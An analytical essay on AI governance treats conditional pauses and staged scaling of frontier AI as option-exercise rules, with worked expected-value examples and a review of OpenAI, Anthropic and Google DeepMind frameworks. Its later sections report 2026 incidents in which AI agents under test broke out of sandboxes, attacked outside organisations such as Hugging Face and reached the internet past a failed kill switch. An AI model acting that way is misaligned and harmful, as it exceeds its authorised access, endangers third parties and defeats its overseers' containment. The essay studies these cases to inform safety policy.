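# Conditional pauses and staged scaling of frontier AI as rules for exercising an irreversible option

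## Irreversible decisions and the value of waiting

Conditional pauses and staged scaling are two ways of governing how fast frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI at a given time, grows in ability and reach. Developers scale these systems by using more computing power, data and training effort, and by releasing them to more people. In staged scaling, a developer proceeds in bounded steps and checks the system between steps. A conditional pause is a halt that begins when one stated condition is met and ends when another is. For example, a company might stop work if it finds that a model can help a novice build a biological weapon, and resume once it has safeguards that block such help.

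Companies have already written rules of this sort. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counts twelve companies that published or updated a frontier AI safety framework in 2025. These frameworks describe how a company plans to manage risks as its models grow more capable. Most remain voluntary, and they often rest on if-then commitments, which require certain safeguards to be in place before work continues on a model that has a given ability.

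Even when the next step is worth taking on average, it can be better to delay it if nobody can undo it and a later decision would rest on better evidence. Economists worked this out in the 1970s while thinking about land and forests.

### Options, exercise and irreversibility

An option is the ability, without the obligation, to take a step now or later. The word comes from finance, where a call option gives its holder the right to buy an asset at a fixed price before a set date. The holder exercises an option by taking the step, defers by staying at the present position while keeping the ability to take the step later, and abandons the option by giving up that ability. An exercise rule states beforehand the conditions under which the holder will do each.

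*Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026), a paper from the venture firm Omega Venture Partners, draws on earlier management research for three requirements that a staged decision must meet to count as an option: a credible right to take the next step, a limit to what the holder can lose, and a real choice later about whether to take that step. A developer that has bound itself to launch on a fixed date, whatever its tests show, has no option because it has left itself no later choice.

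Irreversibility is harder to define. In *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, the legal scholar Sunstein (2008) points out that every loss is irreversible in one sense, because time runs one way. If a government delays an oil project for five years, the project produces no oil in those years. Likewise, if an AI model is paused, a patient it would have helped this year may not benefit when it arrives next year. Sunstein distinguishes two narrower ideas of irreversibility. The first, from economics, concerns the willingness to pay something now to keep choices open until more is known. The second, from environmental ethics, concerns losses that differ in kind from ordinary costs, such as the extinction of a species, and that a single scale of value therefore misdescribes.

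Economists treat irreversibility as a matter of degree. A decision is irreversible to the extent that nobody can later recover, at tolerable cost, the options that were open before it. *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in the OECD's cost-benefit manual, gives the example of a primary forest cleared for farming. A secondary forest may grow back and look much the same, but with a different ecology.

Exposure is the chance of irreversible harm that a decision-maker accepts. Taking a step creates exposure. Testing a dangerous model can also create it, and waiting can too, because models already in service may do damage in the meantime.

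### From forests to factories

The founding papers appeared in 1974. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, studied economic activities with uncertain environmental costs and showed that in important cases the uncertainty itself lowers the net benefit of going ahead. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, considered a ring road around Paris that threatened public forests. He found that a planner who replaces uncertain future values with their averages will choose the irreversible course too often, even if the planner is not risk-averse. Henry published a second paper on the subject that year, *Option Values in the Economics of Irreplaceable Assets* (1974).

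The argument fits into a few lines of algebra, which Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, sets out in their barest form. An owner decides in each of two periods whether to develop a tract of land. Development is permanent, so an owner who develops in the first period has a developed tract in the second as well. The second period's benefits depend on an unknown quantity θ, and the owner learns θ just as that period opens. Write B₁(0) and B₁(1) for the first-period benefit of preserving and of developing, B₂(0, θ) and B₂(1, θ) for the same in the second period, and E for an average weighted by probability. Developing at once is worth

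V(1) = B₁(1) + E[B₂(1, θ)].

Preserving the land for now is worth

V(0) = B₁(0) + E[max{B₂(0, θ), B₂(1, θ)}],

because the owner sees θ first and then takes the better course. An analyst who forgets that the owner will learn something writes max{E[B₂(0, θ)], E[B₂(1, θ)]} as the last term, and so picks the better of two averages. A choice made after seeing the facts is never worth less, on average, than a choice made blind (in mathematics, Jensen's inequality), so the analyst's figure can only be too low. Arrow and Fisher called the shortfall quasi-option value, to keep it apart from an older "option value" that rests on people's aversion to risk. Theirs does not. It exists for somebody who cares only about averages.

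In the OECD's worked example, an owner who keeps a forest for two periods gets 320 if it turns out to hold something valuable, such as rare genetic material, and 60 if it does not. Keeping it for one period and then clearing it brings 140 either way. An owner who waits to decide will keep the forest if it proves valuable and clear it otherwise, getting 320 or 140 rather than the 320 or 60 that comes from committing to preservation at the outset.

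Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck applied this reasoning to business investment in *Investment Under Uncertainty* (1994). In their simplest case, as Fisher retells it, a firm can sink money into a factory that makes one widget a year forever. Next year the price of widgets will rise or fall and then stay at its new level. Under the textbook rule, the firm should build if the expected value of its sales exceeds the cost of the factory. But if the firm waits a year, it gives up one year's sales and gains the chance not to build if the price has fallen. Building now eliminates that chance, so Dixit and Pindyck count its value as a cost of the project. A factory whose expected sales barely cover its construction is therefore not worth building now.

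The case for waiting depends on two conditions, both of which Fisher states explicitly. The decision-maker must learn something by waiting and must be free to use what it learns. The OECD infers that delay gains nothing where ignorance cannot be resolved. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, notes that Arrow and Fisher assumed learning by waiting, in which information arrives with time whether or not anyone develops the land. Some facts about an AI system may come only from building it, which is learning by scaling, and waiting does not reveal those. The theorem also covers only all-or-nothing choices. Where a decision-maker can choose the size of the step, and benefits do not rise in proportion to size, the prospect of learning more does not always justify a smaller first step.

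### Acting now against testing first

Suppose a developer can take a scaling step that yields a gain of 10 units if it is safe and a loss of 200 if it is dangerous, and the chance of danger is 4 percent. The expected value of taking the step now is 0.96 × 10 − 0.04 × 200 = 1.6. A developer that requires only a positive expected value will go ahead.

Now suppose the developer waits a year. The delay reduces the gain from a safe step from 10 to 9, but it allows time for a test that catches 75 percent of dangerous cases and never raises a false alarm. If the test finds danger, the developer drops the step and gains nothing.

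| Case | Probability | Step now | Wait, test, then decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 96% | +10 | +9 |
| Dangerous, test catches it | 3% | −200 | 0 |
| Dangerous, test misses it | 1% | −200 | −200 |
| Expected value | | 1.6 | 6.64 |

Waiting is worth 8.64 − 2 = 6.64, about four times as much as acting. The step's exposure falls from 4 percent to 1 percent.

Almost none of this value comes from the delay itself. If the test catches a share q of dangerous cases, waiting is worth 8.64 − 8(1 − q), or 0.64 + 8q. That exceeds the 1.6 from going ahead at once only if q is greater than 0.12. This threshold is low because the loss is twenty times the gain. Without a test, the developer learns nothing during the year, and waiting is worth only 0.64, less than going ahead at once.

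The developer must also be willing to act on the result. A developer that will take the step whatever the test finds is back at 0.64, however good the test is. If the developer heeds only some of the warnings, the share of danger caught multiplied by the share of warnings heeded must exceed 12 percent. With the test that catches 75 percent of the danger, the developer must heed more than 16 percent of the warnings.

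Waiting remains the better choice under fairly large changes to the other figures. Either the gain from a safe step could shrink to 3.75 over the year, or the test could wrongly and permanently stop up to 58 percent of safe steps, before acting at once became better. The chance of danger matters more. Below about 0.7 percent, the developer should go ahead without the test, since the danger is too small to justify a year's delay. Between 0.7 and about 4.8 percent, taking the step today has a positive expected value, but waiting has a higher one. Above 4.8 percent, nobody should take the step without the test, but waiting for the test and then deciding has a positive value up to a danger of about 15 percent, so the test makes some steps worth taking that otherwise would not be.

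These numbers also help clarify a disagreement about whether Arrow and Fisher's quantity is the same as Dixit and Pindyck's. Fisher presents the two as formally equivalent, while the OECD, citing a 2014 proof by Traeger, treats them as related but distinct. Arrow and Fisher's quantity is the value of the information to a developer who has already decided to wait. In the example it is 6, because the test raises the value of a year's delay from 0.64 to 6.64. Dixit and Pindyck's is the value that the freedom to wait adds to what the developer could have had by acting at once, which is 5.04 (6.64 against 1.6). The difference of 0.96 is what the developer would lose by delaying a year without the test. The relevant figure for a pause rule is 5.04, since a developer deciding whether to pause has not yet accepted that loss.

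The example assumes that the test is harmless, but running a dangerous model may not be. It also puts a single number on catastrophe, and anyone who holds to the ethical idea of irreversible loss will object to that. Finally, it treats the year of waiting as safe, when that year could carry a danger that the step would have removed, such as an attack that only the stronger model could have helped to stop. If that danger also causes a loss of 200 and ends the chance of taking the step later, waiting is no longer the better choice once the probability of that danger reaches about 2.4 percent. The OECD makes the same point about climate policy, where delay avoids unrecoverable spending but allows irreversible warming to continue. For AI, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) compares the future hazard that safety research removes with the hazard that developers incur while they stop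 to do the research, and finds that learning first is not necessarily best.

### What developers scale

Economists had already applied option models to AI. Gries and Naudé (2022), in *Breakthroughs, Backlashes and Artificial General Intelligence*, model a firm trying to build a general AI with human-like or greater ability. Breakthroughs and backlashes change the firm's expected profit at unpredictable times and by unpredictable amounts, and at each moment it can launch, postpone the launch or give up. Tewari models an ordinary company deciding whether to install AI now, run a limited pilot or wait for better models. In this model, a pilot beats waiting exactly when the know-how it builds is worth more than the pilot costs, which is a commercial version of the 12 percent condition. Both models count only the firm's own profits and costs, so neither includes a term like the −200, most of which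 would fall on other people.

There is another difference, easy to overlook. A firm that postpones its launch in Gries and Naudé's model goes on with research and builds stronger systems all the while. It defers one step by taking others. Any talk of pausing therefore has to name the step, and a frontier model passes through several:

- In pretraining, the developer trains a neural network to predict the next piece of text across a very large body of data, which gives the model general competence but not reliable obedience to instructions.
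- In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and the developer's software strengthens whatever earns a reward, which may come from a second model fitted to human preferences or from an automatic check of the answer.
- Internal use begins when the company's own staff put the model to work, on writing code or on research, before outsiders have it.
- In a limited release, the developer opens the model to chosen testers or customers on set terms.
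- In a general release, anyone who signs up can use the model, while it still runs on servers that the developer controls.
- In a release of weights, the developer publishes the numerical parameters that make up the model, and anyone can download, alter and run a copy.

The account of the two training stages is standard, and *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (2026), a tutorial on AI for power grids, gives much the same one. In practice the order is less strict, since staff may use a model while its training continues, and many developers never publish weights. Bengio and colleagues report that recent gains in ability have come increasingly from training after pretraining and from extra computing power when models are used. A pause that covered only pretraining would still allow gains from both sources.

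Releasing a model's weights is the clearest example of an option that its holder can exercise only once. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, observe that a developer can release a closed model's weights later, but nobody can withdraw them after release. A developer that keeps the model on its own servers can still restrict access, monitor use, or roll back a release.

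Any of the six can be the scaling step. The option is to take that step, so taking it is exercise and pausing is deferral. Neighbouring debates use "waiting" in the opposite sense. In the "evidence dilemma" that Bengio and colleagues describe, governments that act too early adopt measures which may not work, and governments that wait hold off while AI development continues. The "wait and learn" that Sunstein discusses in climate policy likewise means delaying cuts in emissions. In both cases the people who wait let the irreversible process continue, whereas here they pause it. Whatever they lose by pausing, including a lead over rivals that they may never recover, counts against deferral.

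## If-then commitments as rules for when to scale

*If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Karnofsky, 2024) describes the pattern that if-then commitments in company frameworks follow. If a model gains a dangerous capability and the matching safeguards are not ready, the developer delays release, further development or both until they are. Karnofsky credits the term "if-then commitments" to another paper. He worked on such policies in 2023 with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. He is married to the president of Anthropic, one of the first companies to adopt such a policy, and discloses a financial interest in Anthropic and OpenAI.

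People who disagree about when dangerous models will arrive can support the same if-then commitment. Those who expect such models soon can support it because they expect it to bring strong safeguards soon, while those who doubt the models will ever arrive can support it because they expect it to require little beyond the testing.

This works because the developer keeps scaling and defers the safeguards until a test suggests danger, then pauses scaling until the safeguards are in place. Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, therefore reserves if-then commitments for safeguards that are expensive or slow to build. Cheap safeguards need no commitment because a developer can add them as soon as a risk looks even somewhat plausible. But a developer that waits for the test result before building a slow safeguard must be ready for a long pause.

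### The parts of a commitment

Karnofsky's worked example is a model that could replace an expert adviser on chemical or biological weapons. Few people have the skill to make such weapons, and even fewer also want to. If a model advised anyone who asked, lack of skill would no longer stop people who want to make them.

He calls the feared capability a tripwire. It is the ability to guide a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance, perhaps more than 10 percent, of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. He imagines somebody with a college education, about $50,000 and six months, but no deep experience in the field. In an exercise rule, the presence of this capability is the state of the world in which the developer should not take the step as planned. Nobody can observe it directly, because the decisive experiment would require novices to build and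 release a weapon.

The developer therefore needs a trigger, an observable result that serves as a proxy for the capability. Karnofsky describes several possible tests, from most to least expensive. Novices could attempt laboratory tasks of similar difficulty with a harmless substitute. A human expert could play the part of the model over chat, which would show where novices get stuck and suggest questions for quicker tests. Or the developer could ask the model questions about chemistry and biology. Most tests in use in 2024 were of this last kind, and were much easier than the dangerous task itself. A model that fails them is probably far from the tripwire, but passing them doesn't show that a model is close to it. Once models pass all the easy tests, Karnofsky proposes using "limit evals", the hardest tests that are practical to run, such as having the model lead an amateur through a safe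 task as difficult as making the weapon. If a model passes that, he thinks the developer should assume a strong possibility that it has the capability.

In the example, the developer may release the model only in ways that reliably stop a determined user from getting the advice, and may store it only where a terrorist group is highly unlikely to steal the weights. The storage condition applies as soon as the model exists, because anyone who has the weights can undo its training to refuse.

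Safeguards give a developer a third choice besides taking a step or dropping it. In the earlier numerical example, a developer that found danger dropped the step and gained nothing. Suppose instead that safeguards, if they worked perfectly, let it take the step for a gain of 5, and that the test catches three quarters of dangerous models. With a 4 percent chance of danger, safeguards raise the value of waiting only from 6.64 to 6.79. With a 15 percent chance, they raise it from 0.15 to 0.71 and so account for most of it. The share of the value that comes from safeguards therefore grows as dangerous models become more common.

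Under Karnofsky's rule, a developer that lacks the safeguards may not deploy or even store the model. It cannot comply if it waits until training ends, so it probably has to pause at the first signs that a model is approaching the tripwire. Work resumes when the developer can put the safeguards in place, however long that takes.

Somebody must also decide whether the trigger has fired and whether the safeguards suffice. Who decides matters as much as the test, because a warning helps only if somebody acts on it. Karnofsky leaves open whether a company or a regulator decides, though he doubts voluntary promises will restrain companies for long and expects the scheme to need outside auditors and eventually law.

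Karnofsky recommends tripwires only for risks where prevention is feasible and a few discrete catastrophes would do most of the harm. If AI made fraud easier, by contrast, society could learn from the first incidents, because early losses would push banks to improve their defences before the damage grew very large. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has a similar filter, under which the company fully tracks a capability only if the harm would be immediate or irremediable, among other criteria. Both filters pick out the cases in which a mistaken step is hardest to reverse and waiting is therefore most valuable.

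### What the companies' rules hold back

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of 2023 came closest to Karnofsky's form. It defined a ladder of AI safety levels, loosely modelled on laboratory safety levels for dangerous pathogens. A model reached the third level, ASL-3, if it substantially raised the risk of someone deliberately causing a catastrophe. Anthropic then had to strengthen its protections against theft and misuse of the model, and it promised to pause deployment and development if necessary to meet these requirements. The 2024 revision kept the structure and added formal reports on capabilities and safeguards, which went to the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer. Anthropic dropped the pledge to pause when it rewrote the policy in February 2026.

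OpenAI's first framework capped the risk that remained after safeguards. Karnofsky reports that OpenAI could release a model only if this risk was rated "medium" or lower, and develop it further only if the rating was "high" or lower. Version 2, of April 2025, replaced these ratings with two capability thresholds in each of three fields: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A High capability significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A Critical capability creates a new kind of risk of severe harm, one without precedent. In cybersecurity, for example, a model reaches High if it automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, and Critical if it finds and exploits unknown flaws in many hardened systems without human help.

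Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), now in version 3.1, relies on Critical Capability Levels. Each level is the minimum set of abilities a model would need to cause severe harm by a given path. An "alert threshold" below each level triggers a closer look. The April 2026 version added Tracked Capability Levels for less severe but still significant harms.

The two current frameworks hold back different steps.

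| Company and level | Further training | Internal use | Outside release |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Critical | Halts until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | Needs safeguards | Needs safeguards |
| OpenAI, High, biology and chemistry | Continues under security controls | No separate condition | Needs safeguards against misuse |
| OpenAI, High, cybersecurity | Continues under security controls | Large-scale use needs safeguards against a misaligned model | Needs safeguards against misuse |
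| OpenAI, High, self-improvement | Continues under security controls | No separate condition | No specific safeguard listed |
| Google DeepMind, Critical, misuse | Continues if security is adequate | Baseline controls only | Needs an approved safety case |
| Google DeepMind, Critical, AI research | Continues if security is adequate | High-risk use needs an approved safety case | Needs an approved safety case |

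Only OpenAI's Critical level stops training outright. The other rules mostly stop release, and a developer that delays release but keeps training has deferred the option to release while still exercising the option to train. OpenAI's High level for self-improvement is weaker still, because it lists security controls without tying them to a particular step. Such a requirement makes scaling more expensive but doesn't determine when it happens.

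Google DeepMind's security condition applies to further training, but the company can meet it by reaching the recommended security level, matching the security that others give to similar models, or judging that the benefits of publishing the weights outweigh the risks. If a model reaches an alert threshold, the company may also update the threshold if it finds the risk acceptable and the Critical level still distant.

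Some triggers describe events that have already happened. OpenAI counts self-improvement as Critical if a model amounts to a superhuman research scientist, or if it has produced a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and kept up that pace for several months. Google DeepMind's first level for AI research likewise requires that a model "has been used to accelerate AI development". A developer that relied on these measures of past speed would exercise the option before it knew whether it should.

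The resumption conditions are less detailed than the triggers. OpenAI's halt at the Critical level lasts until the company has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard, but version 2 of its framework did not contain that standard. OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. On 7 August 2026, however, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model then in development. Later that month, the company was still rewriting the framework, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

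OpenAI's leadership makes the decision under the oversight of a board committee. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes recommendations, which leadership may accept or reject. Google DeepMind assigns the decision to "the appropriate governance function", without naming it.

### How firmly the companies commit themselves

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) grades the written safety commitments of twelve companies. The researchers, from the AI risk organisation SaferAI, adapted 65 criteria from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover four equally weighted areas: how a company identifies risks, analyses them, treats them and governs the whole process. The researchers scored every company on each criterion from 0 to 100 percent, and gave "we may consider" a lower score than "we will".

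The median company scored 18 percent. Anthropic scored highest with 34 percent, OpenAI scored 33, Google DeepMind 20, and Cohere lowest with 8. The researchers chose an aspirational standard, so how the marks were distributed is more informative than the low totals. A company that copied the best practice of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54 percent, three times the median.

Ten of the twelve companies scored 50 percent or more for describing how they decide whether to go ahead or stop. Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and xAI scored 50 percent for a policy of halting development when safeguards fall short, and the other eight scored 25 or less. Eight companies scored 10 percent or less for putting numbers on their capability thresholds, and none scored above 10 for setting measurable standards that its safeguards against misuse must meet, such as a maximum rate at which users can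 trick the model into forbidden answers. Most of the companies have explained their decision procedures more fully than the results that would make them stop.

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* looks more favourable, since it finds conditions for halting development in eight of the twelve policies. METR recorded whether a policy contains such conditions, whereas Stelling and colleagues graded how strong and clear they are. This difference in method does not fully explain the disagreement, because METR's eight do not include xAI, which got one of the four top marks from the SaferAI group for writing that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system". Careful readers will grade promises this vague differently.

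The assessment covers only documents, and a company may do more or less than it publishes. A company that set its threshold far too high could still score well for having defined it. SaferAI also helped G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, write the framework that came third. The scores predate both Anthropic's 2026 rewrite and version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's framework.

The wording of these commitments has begun to matter legally. California's SB-53 requires large developers to publish a framework and sets fines of up to $1 million for each violation of it, though Stelling and colleagues note that it is still unclear what would count as a violation. If a company has promised only to consider a pause, it can decide against one without breaking that promise.

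### Do the frameworks describe real options?

Tewari sets three requirements for an option: a credible right, a limited loss and a real choice later. They go back to the management scholars Ron Adner and Daniel Levinthal, who wrote in 2004 about the limits of applying option theory to business strategy. The frameworks provide a credible right, but they don't limit the loss in the sense that matters most, and they only partly provide a real choice later.

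The right to take the next step is credible because a developer that pauses keeps its models, staff and computers, and neither OpenAI nor Google DeepMind has written a rule requiring it to get an outsider's permission to continue. The right may lose value during a pause if a rival gets ahead. The frameworks allow for this. OpenAI may lower its required safeguards if it confirms that another developer has released a comparably dangerous model without them, provided that it says so publicly, does not meaningfully increase the overall risk and stays more protective than the other developer. Karnofsky also accepts such escape clauses as a stopgap until wider enforcement exists.

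The buyer of a financial option can lose only the price paid for it. An AI company's own loss is also limited, to roughly the value of the company, but the harm to other people from a released weapon or cyberattack is not. Safeguards could limit that harm if a company stated how much risk it would accept and showed that its safeguards kept the risk below that level. Stelling and colleagues found no company that expresses its risk tolerance as a probability combined with a severity. OpenAI defines how bad a severe harm is but not what probability of it the company would accept. The frameworks are therefore rules for exercising an option whose worst outcome nobody has limited, so arguments from option theory that rely on a small stake and a capped loss do not apply to them.

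A firm commitment limits a company's freedom but can still leave it a real later choice, because under a rule of "halt if the model passes this test" the outcome depends on what the developer learns. A company that finds a reason to proceed each time has no more of an option than one with a fixed launch date. Outsiders cannot estimate from discretionary wording how many warnings a company will heed, so the best evidence is its conduct. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that in August 2026 OpenAI paused the Astra work that did not meet its stricter security requirements. The pause at least shows that OpenAI was able to choose to stop.

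### Scale unless danger is shown, or hold unless safety is shown

Karnofsky's commitments let scaling continue until a test gives cause for concern. Critics of that default would reverse it, usually by requiring a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used safety cases. For AI, the argument is typically that the model lacks the dangerous ability, that controls would prevent harm even if it had the ability, or that it is unlikely to attempt harm.

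Both defaults give the same answer when the evidence is clear, but they differ when it is missing or ambiguous, as it often is with AI. OpenAI treats any single attempt to draw out a model's abilities as a lower bound on what the model can do. If so, a clean result cannot by itself establish safety, and a rule that allows scaling after clean results accepts any danger the test missed. Karnofsky replies that probably no one will ever be able to rule out dangerous capabilities completely, and that delay also has large downsides. This is a sound objection to requiring certainty, but a rule could still require acceptable safety, provided someone has said what is acceptable. Stelling and colleagues found that the companies have said almost nothing about this.

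Much of the disagreement depends on how likely one thought the model was to be dangerous before testing it. The earlier step, which brings 9 after a year's wait if it is safe and loses 200 if it is dangerous, is worth taking only if the remaining chance of danger is below about 4.3 percent. If the test that catches 75 percent of dangerous models comes back clean, a developer that started from a 4 percent chance of danger is down to 1 percent and should go ahead. A developer that started from 30 percent is still at almost 10 percent and should hold. It would need a clean result from a test that catches about 90 percent of dangerous models to change its mind. "Scale unless danger is shown" is therefore a reasonable rule for models that are very unlikely to be dangerous, but it stops being reasonable as the initial suspicion rises.

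Company practice has moved in roughly this way. Google DeepMind lets a model that reaches none of its capability levels proceed without further argument, but requires a safety case for external release once a model reaches a Critical level, so the burden of proof shifts at the threshold. OpenAI's announcement about Astra shifted it earlier, at the trigger, because a company that acts because it "cannot rule out" a capability is acting on uncertainty as well as test results. Google DeepMind uses the same words in its tracked level for stealth and situational awareness, which a model reaches when the company cannot rule out that the model would significantly undermine human control.

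OpenAI has since gone further. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and requires a safety review before the model moves from one stage to the next. Each review is a hold point, where the model stays at its current stage until somebody approves the move. OpenAI has also introduced safety cases and asks for stronger evidence of aligned behaviour during training. It still both makes the case and judges it, with its own advisory group and a board committee as the check.

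## What starts a pause and what ends it

By the end of November 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had each halted some of their own work several times. These halts can be compared with the rules the companies had written.

A halt can begin in three ways. In a threshold halt, a developer stops because a model has reached a level set in a rule before anyone tested the model. In an incident halt, it stops because a model has already done something it should not have done, in testing or ordinary use. In a discretionary halt, the people in charge decide to stop although no rule obliges them to and nothing in particular has gone wrong. Anyone who has the rule and the test result can work out that a threshold halt is due. An incident halt depends on an unplanned event and on whether the developer notices it. A discretionary halt depends on managers' judgment, which outsiders usually learn about from the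 announcement. These kinds can overlap, because a developer may write a rule that makes an incident the trigger for a halt.

A halt's scope specifies which steps from pretraining to release must stop, and for which models. A company that stops reinforcement learning on its newest model may still be pretraining the next one and selling the previous one.

A resumption condition is the evidence required before work restarts, so a length of time does not qualify. A pause that ends on a fixed date, whatever anyone has learned by then, is like the year of waiting without a test in the earlier example, which was worth less than going ahead immediately.

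### The attack on Hugging Face and the halts of 2026

In July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, detected an intrusion into its data-processing systems. About a week later, on 21 July, OpenAI announced that its AI had carried out the attack, according to the timeline in KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. OpenAI had been testing the cyberattack skills of agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out long tasks. The tests took place in a sandbox, a computing environment meant to be isolated from everything else, but the agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. Afterwards OpenAI warned of AI systems that take dangerous actions "that no human directed".

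Anthropic then reviewed about 141,000 of its own evaluation runs and disclosed on 30 July that its Claude models had broken into three outside organisations. In a 31 August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, it reported that it had halted external cyber evaluations and had paused its riskier reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks.

The table lists these halts and the others that the two companies made from July onwards.

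| Halt | What set it off | Work that stopped | Terms of restart, or end |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, tool use in research, from July | Incident | Frontier-model runs that could execute code or reach the internet | Run by run, as OpenAI judged each one safe |
| OpenAI, reinforcement learning, two weeks, announced 18 August | Incident, and signs that Astra might be Critical | Training of the latest models meant for release | Hardened environments and wider monitoring |
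| OpenAI, largest planned run, until 28 August | Incident, and signs that Astra might be Critical | That run | Evidence from smaller runs on behaviour, safeguards and alignment |
| OpenAI, Astra research, August | Possible Critical threshold | Training and tests that fell short of the strictest security | A move to environments that met the standard |
| OpenAI, release of Astra, until 3 September | Possible Critical threshold | Release | Safeguards that OpenAI judged sufficient |
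| Anthropic, July and August | Incident | External cyber evaluations and riskier training environments | The training pause lasted several weeks |
| OpenAI, 20 September to 1 October | Incident | Training, evaluation and internal use of the most capable models | Repairs, after agents had attacked the defences |
| OpenAI, GPT-6.1 Astra, 28 September | Discretion | Release | No condition or date reported |
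| Anthropic, next pretraining run, November to January | Discretion | Pretraining of the next model | Satisfactory progress by January, or a longer delay |
| Anthropic, general releases, disclosed 30 November | Discretion | General release of new frontier models | Better detection of misuse |
| Anthropic, internal use of one model, disclosed 30 November | Discretion | Full use by staff | More testing, stronger monitoring and controls |

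Reports disagree about when in September a research model at OpenAI used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* gives 2 September, but other reports point to 20 September. OpenAI disclosed the restart on 23 October, and The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company's statement that it resumed on 1 October, "11 days" after the pause began, which puts the start of the pause on 20 September. OpenAI's incident report dates the escape to the same day, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). *OpenAI pauses training a second time* (Kahn, 2026) reported on 26 September that the escape had happened "just last weekend", which fits Sunday the 20th better than Wednesday the 2nd.

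### Whether a rule required the halt

Among threshold rules, OpenAI's requirement to halt training at the Critical level came closest to causing a halt. When the company announced on 7 August that its Astra model might have reached that level, it also slowed the model's development. A White House official quoted in Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) said the company had informed the administration voluntarily.

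OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company did not formally place Astra at the Critical level until 1 September. By then it had finished its two-week pause and considered its safeguards good enough for release. Four days earlier, it had also restarted its largest run, which was to train future versions of Astra. The rule therefore did not stop any work when OpenAI declared the threshold crossed, because OpenAI already regarded the conditions for continuing as met. Acting on a suspicion in August was more cautious than waiting for proof. But a company that decides when to declare a threshold crossed can delay the declaration until it would no longer force a pause, and outsiders cannot tell from the dates alone whether it has done so.

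The hold on Astra's release more plausibly followed from a rule. External release requires safeguards at the High level too, so the company needed them regardless of the test results.

OpenAI has given slightly different reasons for the two-week pause in reinforcement learning. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, it cited both the attack on Hugging Face and the early evidence about Astra. On 1 September it described the same pause as following the attack. In another post, OpenAI presented the pause as a general commitment "put into action". The commitment is to respond appropriately, which can include slowing or stopping, whenever the company finds that proceeding would pose an unacceptable safety risk. It specifies no observable result as a trigger, so in practice OpenAI has discretion over when the commitment applies.

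Anthropic had even less of a rule to follow, because in February it had dropped its pledge to pause. In August it argued that its most capable models needed no pause as long as its safeguards held, and cited a 186-page risk report, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. That position implies that the failure of a safeguard would trigger a pause, but somebody would have to define failure. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), calls a general pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He adds that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, which makes the trigger a change in the company's beliefs.

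The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra is harder to classify. KTVU reports that OpenAI halted the rollout over safety concerns from its own researchers and said it was balancing the model's capability against unauthorised behaviour. If the model was at the Critical level, as its predecessor was, the framework would have required protection against such behaviour before release. However, the reported explanation does not include this requirement, and balancing capability against behaviour is a judgement by managers rather than a fixed threshold.

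In August, OpenAI wrote one firm pause rule, which covers single runs rather than whole programmes. Automated monitors watch training and evaluation runs in which its stronger models use tools. If they detect a likely violation of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. Unless these teams can conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the activity. The rule sets out its trigger and deadline in advance and puts the burden of proof on those who want to continue. It still depends on a working off switch, and TechSpot reports that OpenAI's "kill switch failed" in the September escape, and OpenAI improved its shutdown systems before it resumed.

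### What stopped and what continued

OpenAI's halts in August were only partial. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that smaller training runs, evaluations, other research and work on products for customers continued. Even within the Astra project, runs that met the new security standard continued, and OpenAI moved its safety and alignment work to the new environments first. The company deferred the largest run while it learned from smaller ones, which is close to what staged scaling is supposed to do, though a large run may also produce behaviour that small runs do not.

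The September pause was broader, covering training, evaluation and internal use of the most capable models. During the pause, OpenAI still used its strongest models to attack its own defences. In these experiments, agents escaped from sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet. The experiments revealed weaknesses before training resumed, but they also created risk, because the escapes were real even though they happened during a test. OpenAI reported that it repaired the weaknesses and tightened its network restrictions.

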